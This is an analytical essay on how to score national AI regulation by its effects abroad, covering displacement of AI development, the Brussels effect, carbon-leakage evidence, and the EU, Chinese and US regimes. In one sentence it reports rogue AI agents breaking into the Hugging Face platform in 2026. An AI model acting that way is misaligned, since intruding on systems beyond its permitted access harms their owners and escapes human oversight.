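# Judging a national AI regime by its effect on other countries and on the AI race

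## Two ways to score a national AI regime

A national AI regime is the set of laws, agencies, voluntary agreements, release policies and export policies by which a country governs artificial intelligence. Scholars and international bodies have begun to grade these regimes, mostly on what a government has set up at home, such as a safety law, an agency with staff, or a duty to report accidents. But a company can train a model in one country, sell access to it in a hundred others, and move its laboratory if it dislikes the rules. One country's rules therefore change risk in places where they have no legal force, and some of that change in turn affects the country that made them.

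A rule can make a country's own AI safer without making the world safer. A strict law, for example, might send developers to a laxer country, where they carry on as before. Conversely, a rule in a country with hardly any AI industry may change little at home but make people in other countries safer, because foreign companies find it cheaper to apply the rule everywhere than to build two versions of a product. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes the dilemma for a middle-sized country: overly strict British rules may deny people in Britain the benefits of AI "without reducing global risks significantly", while doing nothing leaves them open to harm with few tools to defend them.

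Economists call such effects on outsiders cross-border externalities, or spillovers for short, and they can be good or bad. Whether to count spillovers in a country's score involves two questions, which can have different answers.

### Which paths, and whose harm

Any score has to leave out some of the ways a rule can affect harm, so one question is whether to count only effects through AI activity inside the country or also those through foreign activity that the rule alters. The other question is whether to count harm to residents only or harm to anyone.

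It is easy to run the two together, as if looking abroad for causes were the same as caring about foreigners. Taking them separately gives three scores. The narrow domestic score is the change in risk to residents from AI activity inside the country. The full domestic score is the change in risk to residents from all sources, including foreign activity that the regime alters. The global score is the change in risk to everyone, wherever they live. (There is a fourth combination, the harm that home activity does to everyone. It is a fair measure of how clean a country's own industry is, but it leaves out how the rest of the world reacts, which is most of what people argue about.)

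Even a country that cares only about its own residents has reason to use the full score instead of the narrow one. If a faulty AI system cuts power to a hospital, residents suffer the same harm whether the system came from home or abroad. Even states with robust governance stay exposed, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), because AI systems depend on data flows, infrastructure and supply chains that cross borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a system may cause harm outside the country where it was built or trained. In July 2026, rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, the European Commission was asking OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic where their recent safety incidents had affected the EU,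 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A narrow score for the EU would leave out incidents that began in American laboratories, however much damage they did in Europe.

If almost any country other than the United States or China eliminated the risk from its own AI developers, the total risk to its residents would barely fall, because it has so little of the world's AI computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three-quarters of the computing power of the world's large AI chip clusters in the United States and about 15% in China.

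Moving from the full domestic score to the global one is a different sort of step because it requires a view on how much risks to foreigners should count, and data about where companies move cannot settle that. A government can consistently accept the full domestic score and reject the global one. It is much harder to see why a government that cares about its residents would prefer the narrow score to the full one, except on grounds of evidence.

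Those grounds are real, since officials can inspect developers at home far more easily than developers abroad. But current comparisons of national regimes do not provide even the narrow score, because they grade arrangements without measuring changes in risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators across six dimensions. On some indicators, including incident reporting, fewer than 30% of the countries have relatively stable arrangements. The report warns against reading the assessment as a ranking. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes 25 criteria for a country's whole portfolio of laws and guidance, each marked from 1 for an absent provision to 5 for a fully specified one. The paper acknowledges that the marks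 cover what a policy provides on paper and do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. Only one criterion, international harmonisation, deals directly with other countries, through measures such as common standards, cross-border enforcement and research cooperation. If a regime drove its entire AI industry to a neighbouring country with laxer rules, its marks would stay the same because its documents would not have changed.

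### An invented example

Suppose we measure catastrophic risk in points. (Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, including loss of human control over AI.) Without a safety law, an imaginary country's own developers account for 4 points and foreign developers for another 4, and a catastrophe from either source would reach everyone. If the country passes the law, its developers test more and release less, so the risk from them falls from 4 points to 2. But some work moves abroad and a foreign competitor speeds up, so the risk from foreign developers rises from 4 points to 5.

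| Score | Activity it covers | People it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow domestic | Inside the country | Residents | 4 − 2 = 2 points better |
| Full domestic | Everywhere | Residents | 8 − 7 = 1 point better |
| Global | Everywhere | Everyone | 1 point better for each person |

Higher risk abroad cancels half of the gain at home, but the law still leaves residents safer. If foreign risk had risen by 2 points, the law would have helped no one, and if it had risen by 3, residents would be a point worse off than before. The narrow score's main flaw is that it is 2 in all three cases.

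The full and global scores agree in the example because the catastrophe is shared, so the law changes everyone's risk by the same amount. If instead all harm stayed in the country where the activity takes place, and foreign risk rose by 3, both domestic scores would still show an improvement of 2, but foreigners would be 3 points worse off. With equal populations, the law would make the world worse off overall. How much foreigners should count therefore matters a good deal for local harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice, but for a catastrophe that would hit everybody alike, it affects only the size of the score and not its sign.

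Adding the points is only approximate. If a point is one percentage point of probability and the two sources are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 7.84% to 6.9%, an improvement of 0.94 points rather than 1. The difference is negligible at this scale, but the simple sum would mislead with risks of 30 or 40 points.

### The sum of channels

The rise from 4 to 5 abroad was a single number, and a real one would be the net result of several effects, some of them good. Written out, the effect of a regime is

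E = H + D + A + M + L + R

where each letter stands for the fall in risk along one path, so that a negative value means a rise.

- H is the home effect, the fall in risk from AI activity inside the country.
- D is displacement, the movement of regulated activity to another country, which climate policy calls leakage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has firms in mind when it lists relocation to avoid stricter rules among the problems of governing AI. Users can move as well: *The Open-Weight Paradox* names migration of demand to providers outside Western regulation as a likely result of severe limits on access to models.
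- A is the adoption of the country's rules elsewhere, or the Brussels effect. It is de facto when firms apply the rules worldwide and de jure when other states legislate alike.
- M is the effect of released models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters its developer has published, so that anyone can download, run and alter it, and a country's release policy therefore settles part of what people can run everywhere else.
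- L is the effect through the country's lead over its rivals. By mid-2026 independent assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Against a lead that short, a rule that delays American developers by a few months is a large change. Export policy acts on L too, in the other direction.
- R is what rival governments and companies do in response: race harder, hold back, or come to the table.

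All three scores come from this sum. The narrow score includes only H for residents. The full domestic score includes all six terms for residents, and the global score includes all six for everyone.

The narrow score also creates an odd incentive, because a country could top the ranking by being so hard to work in that developers leave. Suppose a developer responsible for 2 points of shared risk moves across the border with the same staff and the same habits. H rises by 2 and D falls by 2, so the narrow score improves by 2 even though nobody is safer.

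An analyst should avoid double counting, because the paths overlap. If domestic rules slow the leader and a rival speeds up to take advantage, the smaller gap belongs under L and the rival's speedup under R. Counting the speedup under both will make restraint look worse than it is.

Whether these terms are positive or negative is also disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against the idea that a country must sacrifice safety rules to keep up with its rivals. It concludes that, in both the near and medium term, deregulation brings no national security benefit and increases systemic risk. If that is right, the costs that critics of regulation put under L and R mostly do not exist. The same paper cites a 2023 warning that less regulated states might gain a competitive edge and start a regulatory race to the bottom, which would make D and R negative for any country that regulates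 alone.

Leaving a term out of the score amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess and often a poor one. A score with one observable term is therefore not necessarily better than a score that adds five conjectural ones. A stronger objection to the conjectural terms is that a government that dislikes regulation can enter a large negative R, and no one can check it. That is a good reason to publish the six terms separately, whatever their total.

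### The baseline

Each term compares the world under the regime with a baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. Suppose home risk was 1 point last year and would have risen to 4 this year as models grew more capable, but the regime held it to 2. The regime then removed 2 points of risk relative to the baseline, even though risk doubled from last year. Because AI changes quickly, before-and-after comparisons will often mislead in this way, usually by making regulation look worse than it was.

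By contrast, the baseline can reduce the credit for promises. If a company signs a pledge to do what it was already doing, H is zero, however good the practice is. A country likewise earns credit under A only for foreign laws that would otherwise not have passed, or would have passed later or in a weaker form. All six terms need the same baseline. It would be cheating to measure the home effect against a world with no rules and the lead against a world in which the rival had also slowed down.

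### Three regimes at the end of 2026

The European Union's comprehensive statute, the AI Act, has since August 2025 required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can also evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The newest provision, in force since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate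 non-consensual intimate images (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

China regulates AI through administrative measures. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI services that can sway public opinion or mobilise the public to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. By 31 October 2026 they had filed 1,245 services, and other firms had registered 955 applications that run on models already filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these are not counts of models. The risk classes also depend mainly on a system's capacity to shape political discourse, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes, so a long register is weak evidence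 about catastrophic risk.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and much of its binding AI law comes from states such as California, New York and Illinois. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord commits them to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors and a board committee to act on the findings, but it has no formal means of enforcement.

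The American regime is also the most likely of the three to change soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The original text of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The proper baseline for judging the bill is a country whose states are busy legislating. Against that baseline, its home effect could be negative if it blocked state rules stricter than its own, even though it would probably look like progress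 next to a country with no rules. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now proposes to override only weaker state laws and let more protective ones stand, which would remove most of that danger. Her Republican co-sponsor had not signed on to the changes by the start of December.

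## Whether AI development moves abroad when one country regulates

People who warn that AI companies will leave a country that regulates them are worried about displacement, the D in the sum of channels. "Leaving" can mean several things, with very different effects on risk. If a startup in Munich creates a parent company in Delaware and keeps its engineers in Munich, Germany loses a headquarters, but the same people go on building the same models.

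### What can move

A company's headquarters are the easiest thing to move, and moving them has little direct effect on risk. It may change which government can give the company orders, but this matters less when a law covers whatever a company sells in a market, wherever its head office is, as the EU's AI Act does. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the Act, notes that some scholars read this reach as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the law by relocating themselves or their systems. Developers may also be able to avoid the law without moving. The same paper cites work on how they could game the computing thresholds in the Act's definition of general-purpose models.

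Training compute, the chips a company uses to train its models, matters more. When training moves to another country, much of the power to inspect the data centre or switch it off moves too. The move raises risk if the new host protects trained models poorly against theft or takes no interest in how the company tests them, but it could lower risk if the new host is stricter.

Staff and investment move more slowly, but the effects may last longer. Researchers who leave take their skills with them and may join a company with worse or better safety practices. Investment abroad pays for laboratories that will stay there even if the government later repeals the rule.

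AI development does not move abroad when a company merely withholds a product from one country. A company that does not launch a model in France still trains it and sells it elsewhere. People in France lose the model's benefits and avoid some local harms, such as bad medical advice, but they get hardly any protection from catastrophe, since someone abroad can still use the model to attack a French power grid.

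Even if no company moves abroad, customers can switch to foreign rivals when a rule delays domestic products or makes them more expensive. Whether this raises risk depends on how careful those rivals are and what they do with the extra revenue.

### How much movement cancels the gain

Suppose AI activity in a country carries risk at a rate r, and a rule cuts the rate to r′ for the activity that stays. A share d of the activity leaves, and the part that leaves runs at k times the old rate. Total risk used to be r and is now (1 − d)r′ + dkr. As long as kr is greater than r′, the new total is smaller than the old one only if

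d < (r − r′) / (kr − r′)

For a rule that cuts risk by 40% (r′ = 0.6r), the break-even share is 67% if displaced activity becomes 20% riskier (k = 1.2) and 29% if it becomes twice as risky (k = 2). The table also gives the break-even shares for a weaker and a stronger rule.

| Cut in risk for activity that stays | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| 40% | 100% | 67% | 29% |
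| 70% | 100% | 78% | 41% |

If companies carry on abroad exactly as before (k = 1), the rule cannot make the world less safe, even if all of them leave. A claim that a rule backfires by driving development abroad therefore needs evidence that the work becomes more dangerous there, not just that it continues. The danger could increase if the new host country has weaker security, or if customers switch to a more careless developer.

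The worst case is a rule that barely reduces risk but drives many companies abroad. If a rule cuts the risk from work that stays by only 10%, and work that leaves becomes twice as risky, total risk rises once more than about 9% of activity leaves. A stricter rule can still reduce total risk when more activity leaves, but it presumably also drives more away.

Frontier development is concentrated in a few companies, so the formula doesn't fit it well, because activity would leave in large blocks rather than small amounts. If one of four equal developers moves, d jumps from zero to 25%. Lost sales count toward d when a foreign rival replaces them. Work that stops altogether does not count, and its disappearance lowers risk further. A startup that would have gone to California anyway for the venture capital belongs in the baseline.

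### Pollution havens and carbon leakage

Environmental economists have long argued about pollution havens, countries whose lax rules attract dirty industry from stricter ones. In climate policy, the same concern is called carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad as a percentage of the fall at home, so at 100% the rise cancels the fall. In the AI example, suppose 10% of activity leaves under the rule that cuts risk by 40%, with k = 1.2. Risk at home falls by 46% of its original total and risk abroad rises by 12% of that total, so the leakage rate is 26%.

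That happens to be close to the average prediction of climate models. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, pooled 25 modelling studies and found leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. (The rate can be negative because a carbon price encourages cleaner technology, which companies elsewhere may then adopt.)

Studies of policies already in force mostly find less leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,122 companies, 261 of them subject to the EU's emissions trading system. It found no sign that these companies had moved emissions out of Europe, even though multinationals should find it easiest to shift production because they already have sites in several countries. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through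 trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and estimates a median leakage rate of about 3% and a mean of 14%. For cement and steel, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* (Teusch and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that leakage through trade offset 13% of domestic emissions cuts.

These averages are all far below 100%, which counts against the idea that national rules generally defeat themselves. But governments had regulated these industries lightly. The OECD's *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024) notes that carbon prices were low in the past and that free allowances may have protected exposed European producers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also limit their conclusion to modest differences in carbon prices. An AI rule that threatened a company's main product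 would give it a much stronger reason to move.

Investment is the other reason for caution. Chen and colleagues report that investment moved out of the regulated area under both the EU system and China's pilot schemes, while the findings on trade in goods and on transfers within companies were mixed. A company may keep its existing cement works open but build the next one elsewhere. AI companies replace their chips every few years, so their investment could move much faster. Even a small displaced share of AI work could also matter a great deal if it went to a reckless developer, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

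In the climate models, leakage also falls a lot as more countries take part. In Chen and colleagues' pooled results, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. In one study they review, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort. AI computing power is more concentrated than emissions. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the capacity of the large clusters, according to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier, so an agreement between them would cover most of the places where a frontier developer could go. A small country acting alone would cover few of those places, and in the OECD working paper small open economies have much higher leakage rates than the rest.

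### The GDPR, and surveys about leaving

The closest precedent in digital policy is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to American ventures, European ones made fewer deals and raised less money afterward. This is reasonable evidence that a digital rule can discourage investment, but it does not show where the money went. The gap would widen whether investors simply funded fewer European companies or moved their money to American ones. If they moved it, each dollar would count twice in the gap, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States.

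Surveys give more direct evidence about leaving, but their headline figures often look weaker when checked against the originals. CCCE surveyed startups in Central and Eastern Europe about EU data rules and reported that 27.3% had considered avoiding the EU market and 4.5% had delayed entering it. Some respondents also called the rules the final push for relocating outside the EU. The sample may have been as small as 22 companies, since 27.3% is six out of 22, 4.5% is one out of 22, and the other percentages in the same passage also fit that total.

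*AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) is the source of the claim that 16% of European AI startups are considering leaving the EU or giving up AI. Liebl and Klein both worked for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, which ran the survey with national AI associations. The foreword includes an appeal to policymakers to find solutions that do not harm innovation. In October and November 2022, the organisers questioned 113 startups in six countries about a draft of the AI Act, almost two years before the Act became law. They did not test how well respondents understood the draft.

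The body of the same report gives the share as around 12%, probably because companies could choose several answers. Eighteen answers would be 16% of the 113 startups but just under 13% of the 142 answers given. About another 16% expected the Act to help their business. The bigger problem is that the figure combines startups that would give up AI, which adds nothing to risk abroad, with startups that would relocate, which might. A later study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classified the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German startups instead of relying on founders to do it. This is a better way to measure how many companies the Act burdens, but it cannot show how many will leave.

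Companies also consider leaving a country for reasons other than regulation. *One in four German startups could leave over lack of capital* (Reuters, 2025) reports a poll by the digital business association Bitkom, in which 26% of 152 tech startups in Germany were considering leaving because they worried that a weak economy would make venture capital hard to find.

Companies that have already moved provide better evidence. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on interviews by the consultancy EY for the bank and the European Commission. EY contacted 440 firms, interviewed 91 and used 71 of the interviews, though the executive summary gives 440 as the number interviewed. Of the 71 firms, 55 had gone to the United States and 13 to Britain. All had moved only in part and kept their technical and research staff in the EU. In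 some cases the American company was little more than a shell to reassure investors and clients.

The most important immediate trigger was that American investors prefer American companies, and in 11 cases investors had explicitly asked for the move. Interviewees complained about the AI Act, but also about the GDPR, tax filings, notaries and employment law. The sample is not representative and includes no companies that stayed, so we cannot infer from it how much any of these complaints affects the decision. It does suggest that a country can lose many headquarters but hardly any research. Companies also began leaving long before the AI Act. According to the bank, nearly 30% of European startups worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021.

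### Regulatory arbitrage and products withheld from Europe

Companies engage in regulatory arbitrage when they exploit differences between countries' rules to avoid the stricter ones. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse this as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces its rules more strictly, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. A company that finds both compliance and evasion too costly can leave the market, as Google did in China when it faced censorship rules.

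Relocation is thus only one of several options, and often an unattractive one. Companies will comply when evasion would cost them more, or when they fear it will bring even tougher rules. Governments also face a trade-off. If they tolerate differences between countries, they invite arbitrage, but if each enforces its own rules abroad, companies have to build separate products for separate markets. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, while cooperating where that benefits them. They also suggest that the Trump administration's January 2025 order, which withdrew several federal AI safety measures, may invite companies to shift operations to the United States. The model is stylised and does not quantify these costs, so it explains what a company might do but does not predict how many will do it.

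In Europe, the visible response from companies so far has been to hold products back. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models there, citing legal uncertainty. Microsoft also delayed its AI assistant in Europe, according to *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* by ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF attributes that delay to uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The delay is a real drawback of European regulation, but it is weak evidence about the effect of an AI safety rule.

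Danny Tobey and John Gilluly of the law firm DLA Piper give further examples in an op-ed for the FII Institute. OpenEvidence, an American medical AI service, withdrew from both the EU and the UK, citing regulatory risk. Since Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, the Act cannot fully explain the withdrawal. Tobey and Gilluly also cite a survey of over 1,000 tech firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply. They do not name the organisation behind the survey or explain how the firms were selected, so the result deserves little weight until those details are known. Even if the figure is right, safety rules may have been intended to make firms remove such features.

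ITIF goes further and claims that foreign digital rules help Chinese companies gain market share. It cites a 2025 RAND study in which the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But the largest gains were in developing countries, where the release of a capable, cheap model explains a sudden jump far better than European regulation does. ITIF also claims that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home, which is hard to reconcile with the security assessments and registers described in the previous section. Customers may still leave regulated companies for unregulated ones, but the growth that followed R1's release is not evidence that regulation drives them away.

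### Whether frontier companies could leave the United States

For catastrophic risk, it matters most whether the few companies at the frontier could leave the country where most of them operate. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) argues that they could. He says supervision works for banks because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which tie them to their home country. An AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source".

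*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues the opposite, that AI companies are tied to the United States by their chips and their money. Advanced chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten without Congress. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can also freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests if he finds an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. This could stop a company from transferring money or trained models. Executives who broke either law could go to prison.

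A frontier AI company also could not move abroad unnoticed. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while the company would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. If it left the chips behind and started again abroad, the US government could press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to supply it. The company would also lose its American investors and every international bank that wants to do business in the United States. Redwood Research concludes that companies will no longer be able to resist regulation by threatening to relocate.

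This is a strong argument about a sudden departure, but it assumes a president who wants to use these powers. That seems fairly safe to assume, since the White House called AI dominance a national security imperative in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. How the courts would rule is also uncertain. They have already ruled against tariffs Trump imposed, although Redwood Research argues that the case was different because tariffs are taxes, not outright prohibitions.

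A gradual move is harder to prevent. A company might open a research office in London one year, rent a data centre in the Gulf the next, and eventually do its largest training runs there. No single step looks like an attempt to escape regulation, and American chipmakers profit from some of them. Redwood Research expects a backlash here too, and points to a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. But the government has since rescinded that rule, and the current administration has been more lenient about chip exports, which suggests that companies could move much of their work abroad before anyone stopped them. Punishing a move to an allied country would also be awkward, though Washington has put pressure on allies before, for instance over chip exports to China.

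Congress can still regulate a company that moves AI development to a Gulf data centre if its head office, bank accounts and cloud providers are American. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on overseas chip rental shows that Washington can extend its rules to chips abroad. The main risk is that lawmakers will write a rule that covers training on American soil but not the same company's training elsewhere.

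Koonin also argues that no jurisdiction can constrain frontier research on its own, because the methods are public, chips are for sale, and a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. This argument would hold even if no company could leave the United States, since developers in other countries are already beyond its reach. But a government can affect the frontier without controlling every rented cluster, because companies there use chips by the million and most of the computing power is in two countries. Koonin's argument does show that American rules cannot stop others from eventually building comparable systems, and how soon they would do so depends on the size of the American lead. He still sees a point in domestic oversight, and recommends that frontier laboratories keep records of tests and incidents for a government body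 to inspect.

Smaller countries have few of these ways to keep a company. They do not control the supply of advanced chips, and a developer can do without their banks. American capital also draws companies away, so a threat to leave is far more credible in Paris or Toronto than in San Francisco. But the effect on global risk is small whether companies stay or leave. Suppose a country's developers account for 1% of global AI risk. A rule that cuts their risk by 40% and drives nobody away lowers the global total by 0.4%. If they all leave and become twice as risky, the total rises by 1%. Such a country can make developers less likely to leave by regulating what they sell to its residents instead of the training they do within its borders, because they can then avoid the rule only by giving up those customers.

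## Whether other countries and companies adopt the rules

The Brussels effect is the main way a jurisdiction with few frontier developers could lower risk beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012 to describe the EU's record of setting standards that companies then followed worldwide.

People now use "Brussels effect" for several different things. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the extraterritorial reach of EU law from other legislatures' decisions to emulate it. An American company that follows the AI Act for its customers in France is obeying a law that applies to it. There is a de facto Brussels effect only if the company treats customers in Mexico the same way, though no Mexican law requires it.

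### When a company applies one country's rules everywhere

Bradford's theory has five conditions, which Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists. In plain terms they are:

1. Market size. The market must be worth so much that a company would rather comply than leave. The EU has about 450 million consumers.
2. Regulatory capacity. The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish breaches.
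3. Strict rules. A product that meets the EU's rules should be legal nearly everywhere else.
4. Targets that cannot move. A company cannot take Europe's consumers to a country with laxer rules, though it can take a training run there.
5. Products that are costly to split by region. If a second version is cheap, the company will make one.

A company complies in Europe because the market is large, the regulator is capable and the customers cannot move elsewhere. Whether it also sells the European version in other countries depends largely on the cost of a second version. Suppose a separate version for the rest of the world costs €20 million a year to maintain, and selling the European version there would lose €5 million in sales. The company will sell the European version everywhere. If the rule makes the product so unattractive that the lost sales would be €50 million, the company will pay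 for two versions. The rules that companies find most burdensome are therefore the least likely to spread this way.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's conditions to the draft AI Act a few months before ChatGPT's release. They paid particular attention to the cost of separate versions. Under some rules, a developer offering separate versions would have to change a basic feature early on and then maintain two sets of software in parallel, which they call early forking. A single compliant version is often cheaper in such cases.

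They tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the Act outside Europe. The draft's duties for high-risk uses would cover an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Within that group, they thought companies were especially likely to apply the rules abroad for medical devices, some worker management systems, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and various government uses, because those markets are more regional. They also expected other countries to copy parts of the law, and thought China more likely to do so than the United States because China had borrowed from EU law before.

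Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, was more cautious. It agreed about AI inside regulated goods such as cars and medical devices, because a factory that makes two versions needs two production lines and two sets of tests. But it expected foreign companies and governments to help shape the detailed standards. For hiring and education, it distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would affect everyone. A vendor that builds a separate model for each employer could follow the rules in Europe and skip the expensive ones, such as human oversight, elsewhere.

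The two forecasts differed on the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Brookings thought most websites would show the notice worldwide because it is trivial to add, while Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance that companies would label AI content outside Europe. Websites could just as easily hide the notice from visitors outside Europe, so being easy to add doesn't mean it will be shown worldwide. The duty took effect only in August 2026.

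Most of the 2022 forecast is still untested, because the high-risk duties it centres on do not apply yet. China has largely developed its own approach, according to Almada, and its rules on generative AI took effect a year before the AI Act became law. The forecast was more accurate about general-purpose models. The draft did not class them as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought amendments might add duties for them and that developers might build in some European requirements regardless. The final Act added such duties, which are now in force.

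### What company disclosures can show

The most cited evidence on companies is a 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% are headquartered outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The foundation calls this a visible and significant Brussels effect, but "not yet broad-based".

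That figure represents few companies. Only 13% of the sample have a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cite the Act, and 47% of the citing companies are outside the EU. Those non-EU companies number just under 100, or about 3% of the sample, and roughly 34 of them are American. Whether 47% is high also depends on how much of the sample is based outside the EU. If the share were three-quarters, a company outside the EU would be less than a third as likely to cite the Act as one inside it.

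The Act binds these companies if their AI systems are used in the EU. Hajdari's article explains this, but also says the companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. Many of the citing companies are American technology and healthcare firms with large European sales, so some of what looks like voluntary adoption is probably compliance with the law.

A citation is also weak evidence of changed conduct. A company may mention the Act because investors want to hear about legal risks, and then carry on as before. The data come from public disclosures and companies' own survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so they record what companies are willing to report. Companies that cite the Act do tend to have an AI strategy and board oversight, but the Act may not be the cause. Large companies with big legal departments are more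 likely both to cite a foreign law and to have a board committee.

The answers about specific practices are less favorable. Only 12.4% of all the companies have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters also reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an op-ed in The Brussels Times, concedes that "influence is not the same as impact", although it welcomes the 47% figure. It also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only the European versions of their services.

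A company's failure to cite the AI Act is also weak evidence that the Act hasn't influenced it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French developer, explicitly mentions the Act in its privacy documents, while providers generally still use the language of the GDPR. But privacy policies are unlikely to mention a safety law, and the study predates the Commission's enforcement powers. A better test would compare the same product in Paris and São Paulo before and after a duty under the Act takes effect.

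### Frontier models and ordinary products

When the GDPR took effect, many companies rebuilt their data systems and then had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews an argument by Christoph that AI rules are easier to confine to Europe than the GDPR. The trained model can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork changes. A provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, and the second tier costs little because the provider has already done the expensive part, training the model.

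Christoph makes a partial exception for frontier models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda goes further, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice all work at the level of the model. The Code sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. If Iradukunda is right, building a different model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the Code would follow it worldwide.

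How far this holds depends on the measure. Protecting a model's parameters from theft protects everyone, since thieves anywhere would target the same file. A developer learns the same thing from a test for dangerous capabilities wherever its customers live, although it could still launch in the United States before finishing a test that only Europe requires. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons is easy to switch on for European users alone, but it would then barely protect Europeans from a catastrophe. The same is true of withholding a model from Europe.

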